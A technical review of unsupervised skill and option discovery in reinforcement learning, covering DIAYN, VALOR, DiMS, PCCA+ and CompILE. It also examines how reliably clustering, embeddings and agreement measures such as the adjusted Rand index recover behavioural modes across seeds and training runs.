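The best-known method for training new skills is DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, designed to work without any task reward. The policy receives a skill code $z$ along with the state, and training pushes different codes towards different states. If $S$, $A$ and $Z$ are the state, action and code, the objective is

$$\mathcal{F} = I(S;Z) + \mathcal{H}[A \mid S,Z], \qquad \text{where } I(S;Z) = \mathcal{H}[Z] - \mathcal{H}[Z \mid S].$$

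Here $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, and the mutual information $I(S;Z)$ is the amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the code. The entropy of the code, $\mathcal{H}[Z]$, is constant because the researchers draw codes uniformly. The term $-\mathcal{H}[Z \mid S]$ is high when the code is easy to infer from the state, and $\mathcal{H}[A \mid S,Z]$ is high when each skill's actions are highly random. Random actions would make skills that visit nearby states overlap, so the skills have to visit states that are well apart to remain distinguishable.

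Computing $\mathcal{H}[Z \mid S]$ exactly is impractical, so a second network, the discriminator $q(z \mid s)$, learns to guess the code from the state. The policy's reward at each step is

$$r = \ln q(z \mid s) - \ln p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that code. Each training episode uses one code from start to finish.

With two skills, $p(z)$ is 0.5. At first both skills behave alike, so the discriminator assigns each a probability of 0.5 and the reward is 0. Suppose skill 1 then visits the top half of a square grid slightly more often, and the discriminator's probability for skill 1 there rises to 0.6. Skill 1 now earns $\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.18$ per step there, while skill 2 earns about −0.22. These rewards lead skill 1 to go there more often and skill 2 to stay away, which makes the discriminator more confident. Once the two skills visit entirely separate states,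 each earns $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per step.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a split into top and bottom halves is optimal when the randomness term is left out, and close to optimal when it is included. By symmetry, a left and right split is just as good, so chance early in training can decide which pair of skills emerges. Knowing that a cell belongs to the "top" skill doesn't help predict whether it would belong to "left" or "right".

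The environment can break such ties. Near the border between two skills, each skill must avoid moves that would cross it, which makes its actions less random. Shorter borders therefore score better on the objective, and a doorway between two rooms is a good place for one. If several training runs all divide a house at its doorways, the layout of the walls is a likely reason.

DIAYN's skills have an internal policy but no learned stopping rule. When Eysenbach and colleagues later combined the skills to solve harder tasks, another network chose a skill and kept it for a fixed time. They set this time to 10 steps for a HalfCheetah jumping hurdles and 100 steps for a four-legged "ant" walking between waypoints. The dwell times in these runs therefore mostly reflect that setting.

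The HalfCheetah skills included running forwards and backwards at several speeds, doing flips and falling over. In Mountain Car, several skills reached the goal without any reward for doing so. Most of these backed up before climbing the hill, while others drove forwards, reversed and then drove forwards again to climb it.

### What the five-seed figure shows

To see whether the results depended on the training seed, the researchers trained DIAYN with five seeds on Mountain Car and on an inverted pendulum. They measured the task reward that each skill would have earned. The distribution of these rewards changed during training in much the same way for every seed.

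"Diversity Is All You Need" reasonably concludes in an appendix that the seed has little effect on the training dynamics. The main text says that varying it "does not noticeably affect the skills learned", but the figure can't show that. Very different skills can earn the same reward. The paper reports that HalfCheetah skills that run in place, flop on the nose or do backflips all score −100. Similarly, skills that split a grid into top and bottom would produce the same curve for the training objective as skills that split it into left and right.

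Another experiment in "Diversity Is All You Need" relies on different seeds producing different skills. It tested whether DIAYN could imitate an expert, using 600 trajectories from a second DIAYN run with a different seed so that none of the trained skills had produced them. Each trajectory was matched to the skill to which the discriminator assigned the highest probability. Policies with 50 skills came closer to the expert's path than policies with five. So a large set of skills from one run can approximate behaviour from another, but this is a weaker result than finding the same skills twice.

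### Distinguishable to a decoder

Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, place DIAYN in a wider family of methods. In each of them, a policy turns a code $c$ into a trajectory $\tau$, and a decoder tries to recover the code. The general objective is

$$\max_{\pi, D}\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\log P_D(c \mid \tau)\big] + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi \mid c)\Big],$$

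where $P_D$ is the decoder's probability for the code and $\beta$ is now the weight on random action. DIAYN's decoder judges each state separately, while that of an earlier method, VIC, sees only the final state. Achiam and colleagues introduced VALOR, whose decoder reads 11 evenly spaced snapshots of the whole run and considers only the changes between them. It can tell clockwise from anticlockwise circles, even if both pass through the same positions. It can't tell apart two skills that stand still in different poses, because nothing changes in either.

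The paper compared VALOR, VIC and DIAYN with 64 codes and three seeds each, and found that they produced similar results on simulated walking and swimming bodies. It also tested a baseline that used random reward functions instead of a decoder. The paper describes this baseline's HalfCheetah results as reasonable when pooled but weak for individual seeds, each of which had little more than one way of running forwards and one of running backwards. This remark doesn't apply to the other three methods, but it shows how pooling can make a method look more versatile than any single policy it produces, since three seeds with two gaits each can give six gaits in total.

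Skills also aren't different modes just because a decoder can tell them apart. Achiam and colleagues trained a simple moving point to produce hundreds of behaviours that the decoder could distinguish, but they caution that this may only divide existing behaviours into finer bins. In more complex bodies, the policy sometimes trivially assigned each skill code a slightly different spot within a small region of states. The decoder might then identify 40 skills in poses that look nearly identical to an observer.

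They also fed blends of two learned codes to the policy. For the point and a simulated ant, the resulting paths changed fairly smoothly from one behaviour to the other. These policies can therefore vary their behaviour gradually even though they were trained only on separate codes, so a list of 64 skills may be 64 samples from a continuous range.

### Mixture skills

A recent method builds both groups and gradual variation into the code. In 2026, Ma, Xuan and colleagues, in *Discovering Mixture Skills for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DiMS, which draws a skill in three stages:

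$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad y \sim \text{Uniform}\{1,\dots,K\}, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(w,y),\, \sigma^2(w,y)\big).$$

The number $y$ picks one of $K$ clusters, and $z$ specifies a particular behaviour within it. The code $w$ sets where the clusters lie. An encoder learns to infer these codes from states while the policy is still exploring, and the policy earns a reward for reaching states that match its current $z$, plus a bonus for unfamiliar states. (The published formula gives the matching reward a minus sign, which would favour states that don't match. The description in the text makes more sense.)

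Ma and colleagues tested DiMS on the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which has 12 tasks for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm called Jaco. Each policy trained for two million steps without a task reward and then had 100,000 steps to learn a task. For the first 4,000 of those steps it tried a randomly chosen skill every 100 steps, then it refined the best one. With ten seeds per task, DiMS had the highest overall score of 11 methods. Compared with CIC, the next-best skill-learning method, it did better on Jaco ($p = 0.03$) and slightly worse on the walker. Replacing the mixture with a plain list of discrete codes lowered performance.

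These scores show that DiMS is good preparation for learning a task, but not whether its clusters are modes. The finished controller uses a single skill code for the whole task, so it never switches between the skills it learned earlier.

A maze experiment also shows that the cluster number $y$ means little by itself. As the researchers increased $w$, the cluster centres moved across the maze, so "cluster 2" could refer to different rooms at different values of $w$.

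### Recovering options from the state space

PCCA+, a clustering algorithm from the study of molecular shapes, is one way to extract options from recorded behaviour. It groups states that an agent moves among for a long time before leaving. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues first count how often each state follows each other state in the recordings and turn the counts into a graph. PCCA+ then computes eigenvectors and chooses the number of clusters in much the same way as the spectral clustering of codebook entries in the previous section.

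PCCA+ uses the eigenvectors differently, to give every state $s$ a degree of membership $\chi_j(s)$ in each cluster $j$. Suppose an agent lives in three rooms with no doors between them. In the eigenvector coordinates, all the states in one room fall on the same point, and the three points form the corners of a triangle. Adding doors shifts the states near a doorway from their own room's corner towards the neighbouring room's. PCCA+ finds the corners and calculates each state's memberships from its position in the triangle. A doorway might belong half to one room and half to the next.

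These memberships supply all three parts of an option for going from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$. The start set is cluster $i$. The internal policy favours actions in proportion to how much they are expected to increase $\chi_j$, and ignores actions that would lower it. The stopping rule is

$$\beta(s) = \min\left(\frac{\log \chi_i(s)}{\log \chi_j(s)},\, 1\right).$$

The option stops with probability 0.05 deep inside the first room, where the memberships might be 0.9 and 0.1. The probability rises to 0.30 when the memberships are 0.7 and 0.3, and the option always stops in the doorway, where both are 0.5.

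In a test maze with three rooms, PCCA+ returned three clusters, one per room. When the researchers gave less weight to transitions that earned a reward, it returned a fourth cluster containing only the goal. The maze was the same in both analyses, so the fourth cluster came from the change in weighting.

The algorithm succeeds in matching clusters to rooms, but we can learn little about the agent from this match. An agent that wandered at random would produce much the same three clusters, because the walls determine which states are connected. If a controller searched the same room by different rules at different times, both searches would fall in a single cluster. The algorithm also constructs the internal policies from the cluster memberships rather than taking them from the controller. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wanted to help agents learn faster, and for that purpose it doesn't matter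 whether any existing controller uses the options.

They also applied the method to Seaquest. The game has too many screens for a graph, so they grouped the screens by running k-means on features from a network trained to predict the next frame. One resulting option corresponded to surfacing for oxygen, which they illustrated with a single randomly chosen game. The example is plausible, given that the Atari maps also contained refuelling clusters, but it doesn't show how many of the other options made sense.

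### Cutting demonstrations into subtasks

Methods that segment demonstrations are closer to what mode discovery needs, because they fit the internal policies to the recorded actions. In *CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2018), a recurrent network reads a recording, predicts where the first segment ends, and summarises that segment as a code $z$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ must then reproduce the segment's actions from the states and the code. The network masks out the segment and repeats the process on the rest. Training adjusts the network and the policy together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

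For a recording with $M$ segments, codes $z_i$ and boundaries $b_i$, the probability of the actions is

$$p(a_{1:T} \mid s_{1:T}) = \sum_{b,\,z}\; \prod_{i=1}^{M} \Big[\prod_{t=b_{i-1}}^{b_i - 1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z_i)\Big]\, p(b_i \mid b_{i-1})\, p(z_i).$$

The factor $p(b_i \mid b_{i-1})$ favours segments of a typical length, which the researchers set in advance.

One test of CompILE used a simulated two-jointed arm that had to touch coloured balls in a prescribed order. A hand-written program controlled the arm and was always given the next target. The recorded observations contained the positions of the arm and the balls but not the order. The program could therefore move the arm left or right from the same observation, depending on its current target, so each target defines a mode in the full sense. The test is unusually relevant because the true modes and the switching times are both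 known.

CompILE trained on recordings with three targets, and the researchers then tested it on new recordings with three or five. The table gives its accuracy in recovering the exact boundaries, averaged over five training runs, and an F1 score that also accepts boundaries one step off. (F1 combines the share of true boundaries found with the share of predicted boundaries that are right.)

| Method | Exact, 3 targets | Exact, 5 targets | F1 within one step, 3 targets | F1 within one step, 5 targets |
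|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary wherever an action is surprising | 24.8% | 21.6% | 47.1% | 54.4% |
| CompILE | 62.0% | 41.7% | 78.9% | 74.0% |
| CompILE, trained with the true targets | 99.5% | 98.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CompILE, trained with the true boundaries | 99.8% | 98.8% | 100% | 99.8% |

The same kind of network finds almost every boundary when trained with labels, so it can represent the right segmentation, but it often learns a different one without them. This happens even though the task provides a strong cue, in that a ball disappears from the observation as soon as the arm touches it. A neural controller may switch modes without any such visible event.

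CompILE was also given the correct number of segments in these tests, which someone searching a finished controller for modes would not know. When Kipf and colleagues trained it with four segments for three targets, exact accuracy fell from 62.0% to 53.4%. With five segments it fell to 29.8%, less than half the original figure, though they describe the decline as slight.

CompILE did better in a grid world where an agent had to pick up objects, reliably finding the boundaries between subtasks, including in recordings with five subtasks. It did less well when the agent only had to walk to the objects, partly because the agent sometimes crossed another object on the way, which made the true boundary ambiguous.

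A method can find the right boundaries between segments and still describe the segments wrongly. In the grid world, the instructions referred to types of object, such as "visit tree", but CompILE's codes mostly reflected locations. The policy-based clusters of Takeball runs also mostly reflected locations.

### Skill numbers are arbitrary

Two analyses that find the same skills will probably number them differently. Swapping codes 1 and 2 in both a trained DIAYN policy and its discriminator does not change the probability of any trajectory, the rewards or the objective. With ten codes, as in CompILE's grid world, there are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ equally good numberings. Achiam and colleagues describe the meaning of a code as "arbitrarily assigned" during training.

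This ambiguity is harmless as long as people match skills by behaviour before comparing them, but it would be dangerous on a car's display. If the manufacturer retrained the network and kept the old labels, "skill 4" could change from meaning gentle braking to meaning an emergency stop.

### One option or two?

The ambiguity in where options begin and end is more troublesome. Suppose one option explains ten consecutive steps. We can replace it with two five-step options that both use its internal policy. These assign each action the same probability as the original did, so a method that only maximises the probability of the recordings cannot distinguish between the two descriptions.

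Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, point out two extreme cases. One skill for each entire trajectory can reproduce the recordings perfectly, and so can one skill for each step. They propose to choose, among the descriptions that fit well enough, the one with the shortest message. If the model already contains the skills, a person who wants to transmit a trajectory only has to send the name of each new skill when it starts. The average length of this message is

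$$\mathcal{L} = n_s\,\mathcal{H}[z],$$

where $n_s$ is the average number of skills per trajectory and $\mathcal{H}[z]$ is the entropy of the skills in bits.

Suppose a robot makes three fetches per run, each time choosing one of four objects at random. A run takes 30 steps, and the robot uses its four basic moves equally often.

| Description | Skills per run | Entropy per skill | Message length |
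|---|---|---|---|
| One skill per step | 30 | 2 bits | 60 bits |
| Each fetch cut into two skills | 6 | 3 bits | 18 bits |
| One skill per fetch | 3 | 2 bits | 6 bits |
| One skill per run | 1 | 6 bits | 6 bits |

The penalty on switching rules out the needless cuts, but it doesn't distinguish between the last two rows. There are $4^3 = 64$ possible runs, so naming a whole run takes 6 bits, the same as naming its three fetches. If some sequences of objects were more common than others, using one skill per run would take fewer bits. That requires 64 skills instead of four, but the formula doesn't count the size of the model. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't minimise model size directly, and they rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions. Their model also has a fixed number of skill codes, which would exclude the last row if that number were below 64.

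They also force every skill to last at least three steps during training, which otherwise tended to get stuck on single-step skills even though these score poorly on the objective.

A penalty on switching can also hide a real mode if it is brief. Suppose the robot follows a different rule for three steps in the middle of a fetch. The surrounding skill gives each of those actions a probability of 0.6, while a separate skill would give 0.9. Using the separate skill saves $3\log_2(0.9/0.6) \approx 1.8$ bits in encoding the actions. But it also requires encoding two more skill labels, one for the brief skill and one for the skill that resumes afterwards, at about 2 bits each. If the method gives equal weight to the bits for actions and the bits for labels, it will absorb the brief mode into the surrounding skill.

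*Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024) describes a similar method that encourages fewer switches, limits the number of skills and then keeps only those that appear often enough in the recordings. This is sensible for building a library of reusable skills, but it could be the wrong choice for supervising a controller because it might delete a rare emergency behaviour.

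One can test a doubtful boundary between two segments by using each segment's internal policy to predict the actions in the other. If both policies predict these actions as accurately as those in their own segments, the boundary probably doesn't mark a change of rule. If both fail, the segments may follow different rules, or they may just contain different states, as neighbouring phases of HalfCheetah's stride do. The comparison is fair only for states that occur in both segments.

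No penalty on switching can show when the imaginary car changes from early to late braking. Both options prescribe the same steady driving on an empty road, so the switch could come after one minute or nine without changing the probability of any action or the length of the message. CompILE favours segments of a typical length, so it would pick a time for the switch, but that time would reflect the researchers' setting. Putting a lorry in the car's way after different lengths of empty road could show when the change really happens.

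## Whether the clusters recur across training runs and methods

CompILE's typical segment length affects where it cuts a recording, and every method in the earlier sections has settings of this kind. A cluster is more convincing if it survives a change in them. Someone repeating an analysis of the imaginary car could change five things:

- the random start of the clustering algorithm
- the recorded drives
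- the number of clusters
- the clustering method, or the embedding before it
- the training seed of the network

Changing any of these except the training seed leaves the controller unchanged, so the comparison tests how well the clusters describe one network. If a new random start moves the border between "early braking" and "late braking", the labels depend partly on chance. A new training seed produces a different controller, so that comparison shows whether networks trained the same way share their modes. The driver of a car whose network never changes may not need to know this, but it matters a great deal to a manufacturer that replaces the network every few months, because drivers will carry over what they learned about the old one.

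The table lists what researchers varied in the cases so far. A dash means that the main results include no such comparison.

| Case | Random start | Recordings | Number of clusters | Method or embedding | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari players | – | – | 15 to 25 | Time windows of 1 to 7 steps; with and without t-SNE | – |
| Mountain Car (Remman and Lekkas) | – | – | 17 or 42, set by the algorithm | With and without PaCMAP | – |
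| HalfCheetah (Yasui and colleagues) and follow-up | Probably, with 10 seeds | – | 2 to 20 | Two sets of features, two selection criteria | – |
| Odour tracker | No clustering | – | – | – | 5 of 14 networks |
| Virtual rodent | – | – | – | Watershed for naming, k-means for comparison | One to three policy layers |
| Mazes and Procgen (Li and colleagues) | No clustering | – | – | – | Three architectures, two training methods |
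| Mixtures of known policies (Hu and colleagues) | At least 10 seeds | – | Up to three times the true number | Six methods | – |
| CompILE | Five training runs | – | Three to five segments | – | – |
| DIAYN | – | – | – | – | Five seeds |

Researchers mostly varied the number of clusters or the method, often to pick a result rather than to check whether the results agreed. When they varied the trained network, they didn't match clusters between networks. Four of the five odour trackers shared a funnel and a loop, and the DIAYN comparison covered only the rewards that skills would earn.

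### Measuring agreement

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so a measure of agreement has to ignore them. The adjusted Rand index does this by looking at pairs of time steps. A clustering "joins" a pair if it puts both steps in the same cluster. Suppose there are $T$ pairs in total, one clustering joins $A$ of them, the other joins $B$, and $N$ pairs are joined in both. The index is

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{N - AB/T}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - AB/T}.$$

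The term $AB/T$ is the number of pairs that both would join by chance if someone shuffled the labels.

Take 12 time steps. One clustering has two clusters of six, and the other cuts each of these in half, which gives four clusters of three. There are 66 pairs. The coarse clustering joins $2 \times 15 = 30$ of them and the fine one joins $4 \times 3 = 12$, all of which the coarse one joins too. So

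$$\text{ARI} = \frac{12 - 5.45}{21 - 5.45} \approx 0.42.$$

The index is well below 1 even though the two clusterings never contradict each other. Swapping one step between the two clusters of six produces a clustering that does contradict the original. Each of these two clusterings joins 30 pairs of steps, and they share 20, so the index is about 0.39, almost the same as in the first comparison.

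Homogeneity and completeness tell the two cases apart. If $C$ is the coarse clustering, $F$ the fine one and $H$ entropy,

$$\text{homogeneity} = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid F)}{H(C)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{H(F \mid C)}{H(F)}.$$

Homogeneity is 1 if the fine label always determines the coarse one. In the example with halved clusters, homogeneity is 1 and completeness is 0.5, which indicates nesting. In the example with swapped steps, both are about 0.35. A comparison of the 17 and 42 clusters in Mountain Car should therefore report homogeneity and completeness as well as the index. High homogeneity isn't enough by itself, since a clustering that gave every time step its own cluster would also score 1.

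The correction for chance can also mislead on recordings of behaviour, because it assumes that labels can be shuffled step by step, whereas a controller usually stays in a cluster for a while. For example, a 12-step recording might form a closed loop, with six consecutive steps in one cluster and six in the other. If a copy of these labels is slid round the loop to a random position, the index averages 0.29, even though the position has nothing to do with the behaviour. This average falls as a recording includes more visits to each cluster. Sliding one label sequence against the other many times and recording the index each time gives a fair baseline.

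Comparing clusterings also requires deciding how to treat noise points. Remman and Lekkas assign each noise segment to the cluster whose $n$ nearest segments are closest on average, and repeat this until the clusters stop changing. This adds another setting, $n$, and the assigned segments may move between clusters more easily than the rest, so it would be sensible to compute agreement with and without them.

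### Repeating the analysis of one controller

Tests on mixtures of known policies show that an average over random starts can be misleading. For SORL, one of the baselines, Hu and colleagues report a mean normalised mutual information (NMI) of 0.12 on HalfCheetah, with a standard deviation of 0.33. If 12% of the attempts recovered the two policies perfectly and the rest found nothing, the standard deviation would be 0.325. SORL therefore probably succeeded completely in a few attempts and failed in the others, rather than finding roughly the right groups each time.

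Other methods fail in the same way every time, as k-means did on the elongated cloud in the first section. On the Ant data, k-means on total reward scored 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.00.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) tests whether sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts learn similar features from two large robot policies, X-VLA and Cosmos. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes each set of activations with a few features from a long learned list. Five autoencoders trained on the same activations with different seeds produced features with similar timing. In X-VLA, for instance, the strongest features were mostly inactive at first and stayed active once the robot began to handle the object. But the comparison shows the five most stable features, so the selection guarantees some agreement. The proportion of all features that recur would be more informative.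 The test also didn't retrain the policies, so it can't show whether a retrained policy would have the same features.

*Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, the HalfCheetah follow-up, compares two methods on three simulated bodies. It mentions one pre-trained policy per body, so its ten seeds probably varied the UMAP embedding rather than the training. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of clusters.

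| Body | States only, lowest entropy | States and actions, fewer self-transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.0 ± 0.0 | 10.3 ± 1.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.0 ± 1.8 | 7.7 ± 2.0 |
| Walker2D | 6.3 ± 0.9 | 12.3 ± 5.3 |

On Ant, the older method returned six clusters every time, but the newer method found about ten in the same kind of recording, so the older method's consistency is not strong evidence for six phases. On HalfCheetah, the two methods' average cluster counts nearly match, but two clusterings can have eight clusters each and still put the boundaries in completely different places. Publishing the adjusted Rand index between seeds and between methods would show how closely the clusterings agree.

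The silhouette score doesn't show which number of clusters is right either. On Ant, it was higher for the older method, at 0.474 compared with 0.422. The follow-up explains that splitting a continuous movement into more pieces brings neighbouring clusters closer together, so the score tends to be higher for coarse divisions whether or not they are real phases.

### What t-SNE and UMAP can add

An embedding can create clusters before the clustering algorithm runs. t-SNE has a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours to keep close to each point. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson embedded random points from a single round cloud, and at very low perplexity the map showed distinct clumps. They also showed that the sizes of clusters on the map and the gaps between them may mean nothing.

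This matters for recordings of a controller because successive moments resemble each other. With 120,000 Atari moments and a typical perplexity of 30, each point's position depends mainly on its similarity to about 0.025% of the data. Many of those nearest neighbours may be the frames just before and after it, so a cluster on the map could be one stretch of one game. Counting how many games contribute to each cluster would show whether this is the case.

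The large-scale layout also depends on where the points start. Kobak and Linderman (2021) found that both t-SNE and UMAP preserve large-scale structure poorly from random starting positions and much better from positions based on the data, such as the first two principal components. The usual software started the two methods differently, which undermines the common argument that UMAP preserves large-scale structure better than t-SNE.

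The results for the simulated runners suggest that the layout of the UMAP plot is less repeatable than the transitions between clusters, so a neat ring on one plot is weak evidence about a gait. *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* scores how consistently a stride circles the centre of the plot, from 0 (no preferred direction) to 1. For HalfCheetah, the older method's circling score was 0.614, with a standard deviation of 0.206, while its score for regular transitions was 0.775, with a standard deviation of 0.099. For Ant, even the newer method's circling score had a standard deviation of 0.292.

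Linderman and Steinerberger proved that t-SNE, under suitable settings, can separate clusters that are already well separated in the original data. Because the proof assumes this separation, it helps little with a controller whose activations vary continuously, where it is unclear whether any gap existed before the embedding.

### Why no method can settle the matter

Better algorithms won't remove all of these choices. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), Jon Kleinberg considered any procedure that takes the distances between points and returns a grouping. He set out three properties that one might want:

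- *Scale invariance*: measuring every distance in feet instead of metres doesn't change the groups.
- *Richness*: for every possible grouping, there are some distances that would produce it.
- *Consistency*: moving points closer together within groups, and groups further apart, doesn't change the groups.

Kleinberg proved that no clustering procedure has all three of scale invariance, richness and consistency. K-means with a fixed $k$ lacks richness because it can only return $k$ groups. A rule that joins all points less than five metres apart lacks scale invariance.

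If we try to fix that rule by making the threshold a fraction of the largest distance in the data, it no longer satisfies consistency. Suppose a car brakes at 35, 60 or 100 metres, and the rule joins points whose gap is less than 30% of the full range. The range is 65 metres and the threshold 19.5, so the rule returns three groups. If the longest braking distance is 200 metres instead, the range grows to 165 metres and the threshold to 49.5, so the rule merges the late braking at 35 metres with the early braking at 60 only because the third behaviour moved further away.

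Consistency is arguably too strong a requirement, because if some points in a group move much closer together than the others, the group may really have split in two. Ackerman and Ben-David (2008) showed that similar requirements are compatible if they apply to a score for the quality of a clustering instead of a procedure that returns one. Kleinberg's theorem means that a researcher has to give up one of the three properties, and different researchers may give up different ones. It doesn't show that groups never exist, and it has no bearing on whether a controller has modes.

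A popular way to choose the number of clusters is to draw several samples, cluster each, and keep the number that gives the most repeatable result. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál explained why this can fail. With large samples and an algorithm that always finds the best grouping, the result is stable if there is one best grouping and unstable if symmetry makes several equally good, whether or not the number of clusters is right.

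For example, suppose a car brakes at 20, 24 or 30 metres, equally often, and we run k-means with two clusters. Grouping 20 with 24 gives a sum of squares of 8 for every three runs, while grouping 24 with 30 gives 18. Every large sample therefore produces the same two clusters, and they pass a stability test even though the car has three braking distances.

If the distances are 20, 25 and 30 metres, joining the middle group to either neighbour gives the same squared error, 12.5. K-means then joins it to whichever neighbour has fewer runs in the sample. When two samples produce different groupings, the adjusted Rand index between them is about 0.1. Two clusters is still the wrong number for a car with three braking distances, but the test now rejects it.

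If the states of a running stride lie evenly around a loop, the symmetry lets us rotate all the cluster borders without worsening the fit. New samples will then give new borders even if every stride is identical. If the runner moves more slowly through one part of the stride, more states will collect there, and the borders may fall in similar places each time. That consistency would reflect the runner's speed and need not mark any change in how the network responds.

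### Several methods on the same mice

Biologists have compared more clustering methods on the same recordings than researchers who study controllers. Their programs track points on an animal's body in a video and divide its movement into short "syllables" such as turning or grooming. B-SOiD finds the syllables by clustering, while VAME and keypoint-MoSeq use hidden Markov models, which assume the animal switches between a limited number of hidden states.

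Weinreb and colleagues (2024), who developed keypoint-MoSeq, compared it with alternatives including B-SOiD and VAME. They found keypoint-MoSeq better at locating transitions between movements and matching human annotations. They also found that an algorithm can produce spurious states by mistaking frame-to-frame jitter in the tracked points for a change in behaviour.

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, tested their own method, MCD, on recordings from the keypoint-MoSeq study. MCD describes each moment as a mixture of movement patterns instead of giving it one label. They compared it with keypoint-MoSeq, with the clustering method SemiSeg, and with OPAL, which learns skills from recordings. A small network predicted human labels more accurately from MCD's output than from the output of the other three.

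In both studies, the researchers' own method came first. This doesn't make either result wrong, but an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Wang and colleagues also show where the methods disagree in a sequence of 250 frames, about eight seconds long. Keypoint-MoSeq gave the same syllable to two clips that they describe as turning and grooming. SemiSeg's internal description was almost identical for three clips that alternated between the two. In another clip, the mouse walked and sniffed at once, which no single label can express. If one program labels that clip as walking and another labels it as sniffing, they will disagree without either being wrong. Wang and colleagues chose these clips to illustrate MCD, so the clips don't show how common such cases are.

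Accuracy against human labels doesn't measure how well two methods agree with each other. If there are two possible labels and each method is right on 80% of frames, the methods could make the same mistakes and agree on every frame, or make mistakes on entirely different frames and agree on only 60%. The disagreements are worth examining separately, since frames on which several methods agree are better candidates for distinct behaviours.

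Another experiment in the same study matched 19 clusters of strokes, drawn by monkeys on a touchscreen, to known stroke types. Hungarian matching, which pairs clusters with types in the way that gives the most matches, produced 89.8% agreement. The chance level was 14.7%, although guessing among 19 equally common types would be right only 5.3% of the time. Chance was probably higher partly because the pairing was chosen after seeing the data. Studies that match modes between two controllers this way need a chance level that includes the matching step.

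### Comparing networks whose units don't correspond

Unit 12 in one network has no particular relation to unit 12 in another. Even within a single network, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes where the activations lie but leaves the behaviour exactly the same. Cluster centres from one network therefore can't be used to label another unless the researcher first finds a way to relate the two.

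The simplest way to compare clusters from two training runs is to replay the same observations through both networks. The researcher clusters each network's activations separately, then computes the agreement between the two sets of labels at the same time steps. If the networks are recurrent, the researcher has to replay each recording from the beginning, because the hidden state depends on earlier observations.

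The choice of recordings can bias this comparison. When one car's recordings are replayed through another car's network, the second network's outputs don't affect what happens next. If the second network would have braked at 60 metres but the recorded car braked at 35, the recording includes situations that the second network would never have reached by itself. Its activations in those situations may form clusters that don't occur when it drives.

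*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a sensible choice of situations, though its aim is to train policies that behave alike. If $\mathcal{A}$ is a training algorithm and $d^\pi$ the distribution of states that a policy $\pi$ visits, it compares policies over

$$\mu_{\text{ref}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \mathcal{A}}\,[d^{\pi}],$$

the average of the states that policies from separate training runs visit. For two cars, this means mixing recordings from both. The study also notes that policies which always output the same action would agree perfectly, so consistency needs a second criterion such as reward. Clusterings have the same problem, since two analyses that put everything in one cluster never disagree.

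Even when clusters agree well across networks, the agreement may come from the observations rather than from training. For example, two networks that both encode speed will both have a "fast" and a "slow" cluster. The untrained network proposed as a control for the Atari clusters would help test this, as would clustering the observations directly. If the agreement comes from training, the trained networks' clusters should match each other better than they match those of either control.

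The alternative is to align the activations first. A common method, SVCCA, reduces each network's activations with PCA, typically keeping about 95% of the variance, and then applies canonical correlation analysis to the two reduced sets. The PCA step may discard the memory of an empty road. The alignment can also stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the distances that k-means uses.

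### What separately trained networks share

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) made the largest comparison of this kind in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. For each task, they trained 2,880 networks, using 30 training seeds for each of the 96 combinations of four recurrent architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

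In one of the three tasks, a network receives three streams of occasional +1 or −1 pulses and has to output the latest pulse in each stream, which gives $2^3 = 8$ possible combinations to remember. PCA plots looked similar in every architecture, with the activity tracing the corners of a cube. But SVCCA showed systematic differences, with networks grouping by architecture and activation function. In some comparisons, a trained network was more similar to an untrained one of the same type than to a trained one of another type.

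Maheswaranathan and colleagues then compared the networks by their fixed points, hidden states that don't change while the input is constant. A representative network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination, and several unstable ones between them. The researchers started the network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. This gave a graph whose nodes were fixed points and whose edges were the probabilities of moving between them. To match nodes across networks, they ordered the nodes by the output each produced.

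These graphs were much more similar across architectures than the SVCCA results were. In a second task, the networks produced waves of different frequencies, and the trajectory for each wave circled a single fixed point in nearly all architectures.

K-means depends on distances, which varied with the architecture, so the cluster borders may well change when a designer switches to another type of network. The places where the hidden state comes to rest seem more likely to recur. The tests for discreteness described for recurrent policies check for these resting places, and would probably be a better basis for comparing controllers than the clusters.

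Controllers may not agree with each other this closely. The memory task can't be solved without distinguishing eight combinations, so every successful network has to store them somehow. Ordinary driving doesn't require a car to brake later after an empty road, so that habit could easily appear in one driving network and not in another, even if both keep the same record of the traffic. The memory-task networks also received inputs that didn't depend on their outputs, while a controller's actions change what it observes next.

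The comparison of graphs left out networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. These networks made up less than 10% of the population, so the main finding probably stands. But a safety assessor would most want to see them, because a controller with a ninth resting state might have a mode that the others lack.

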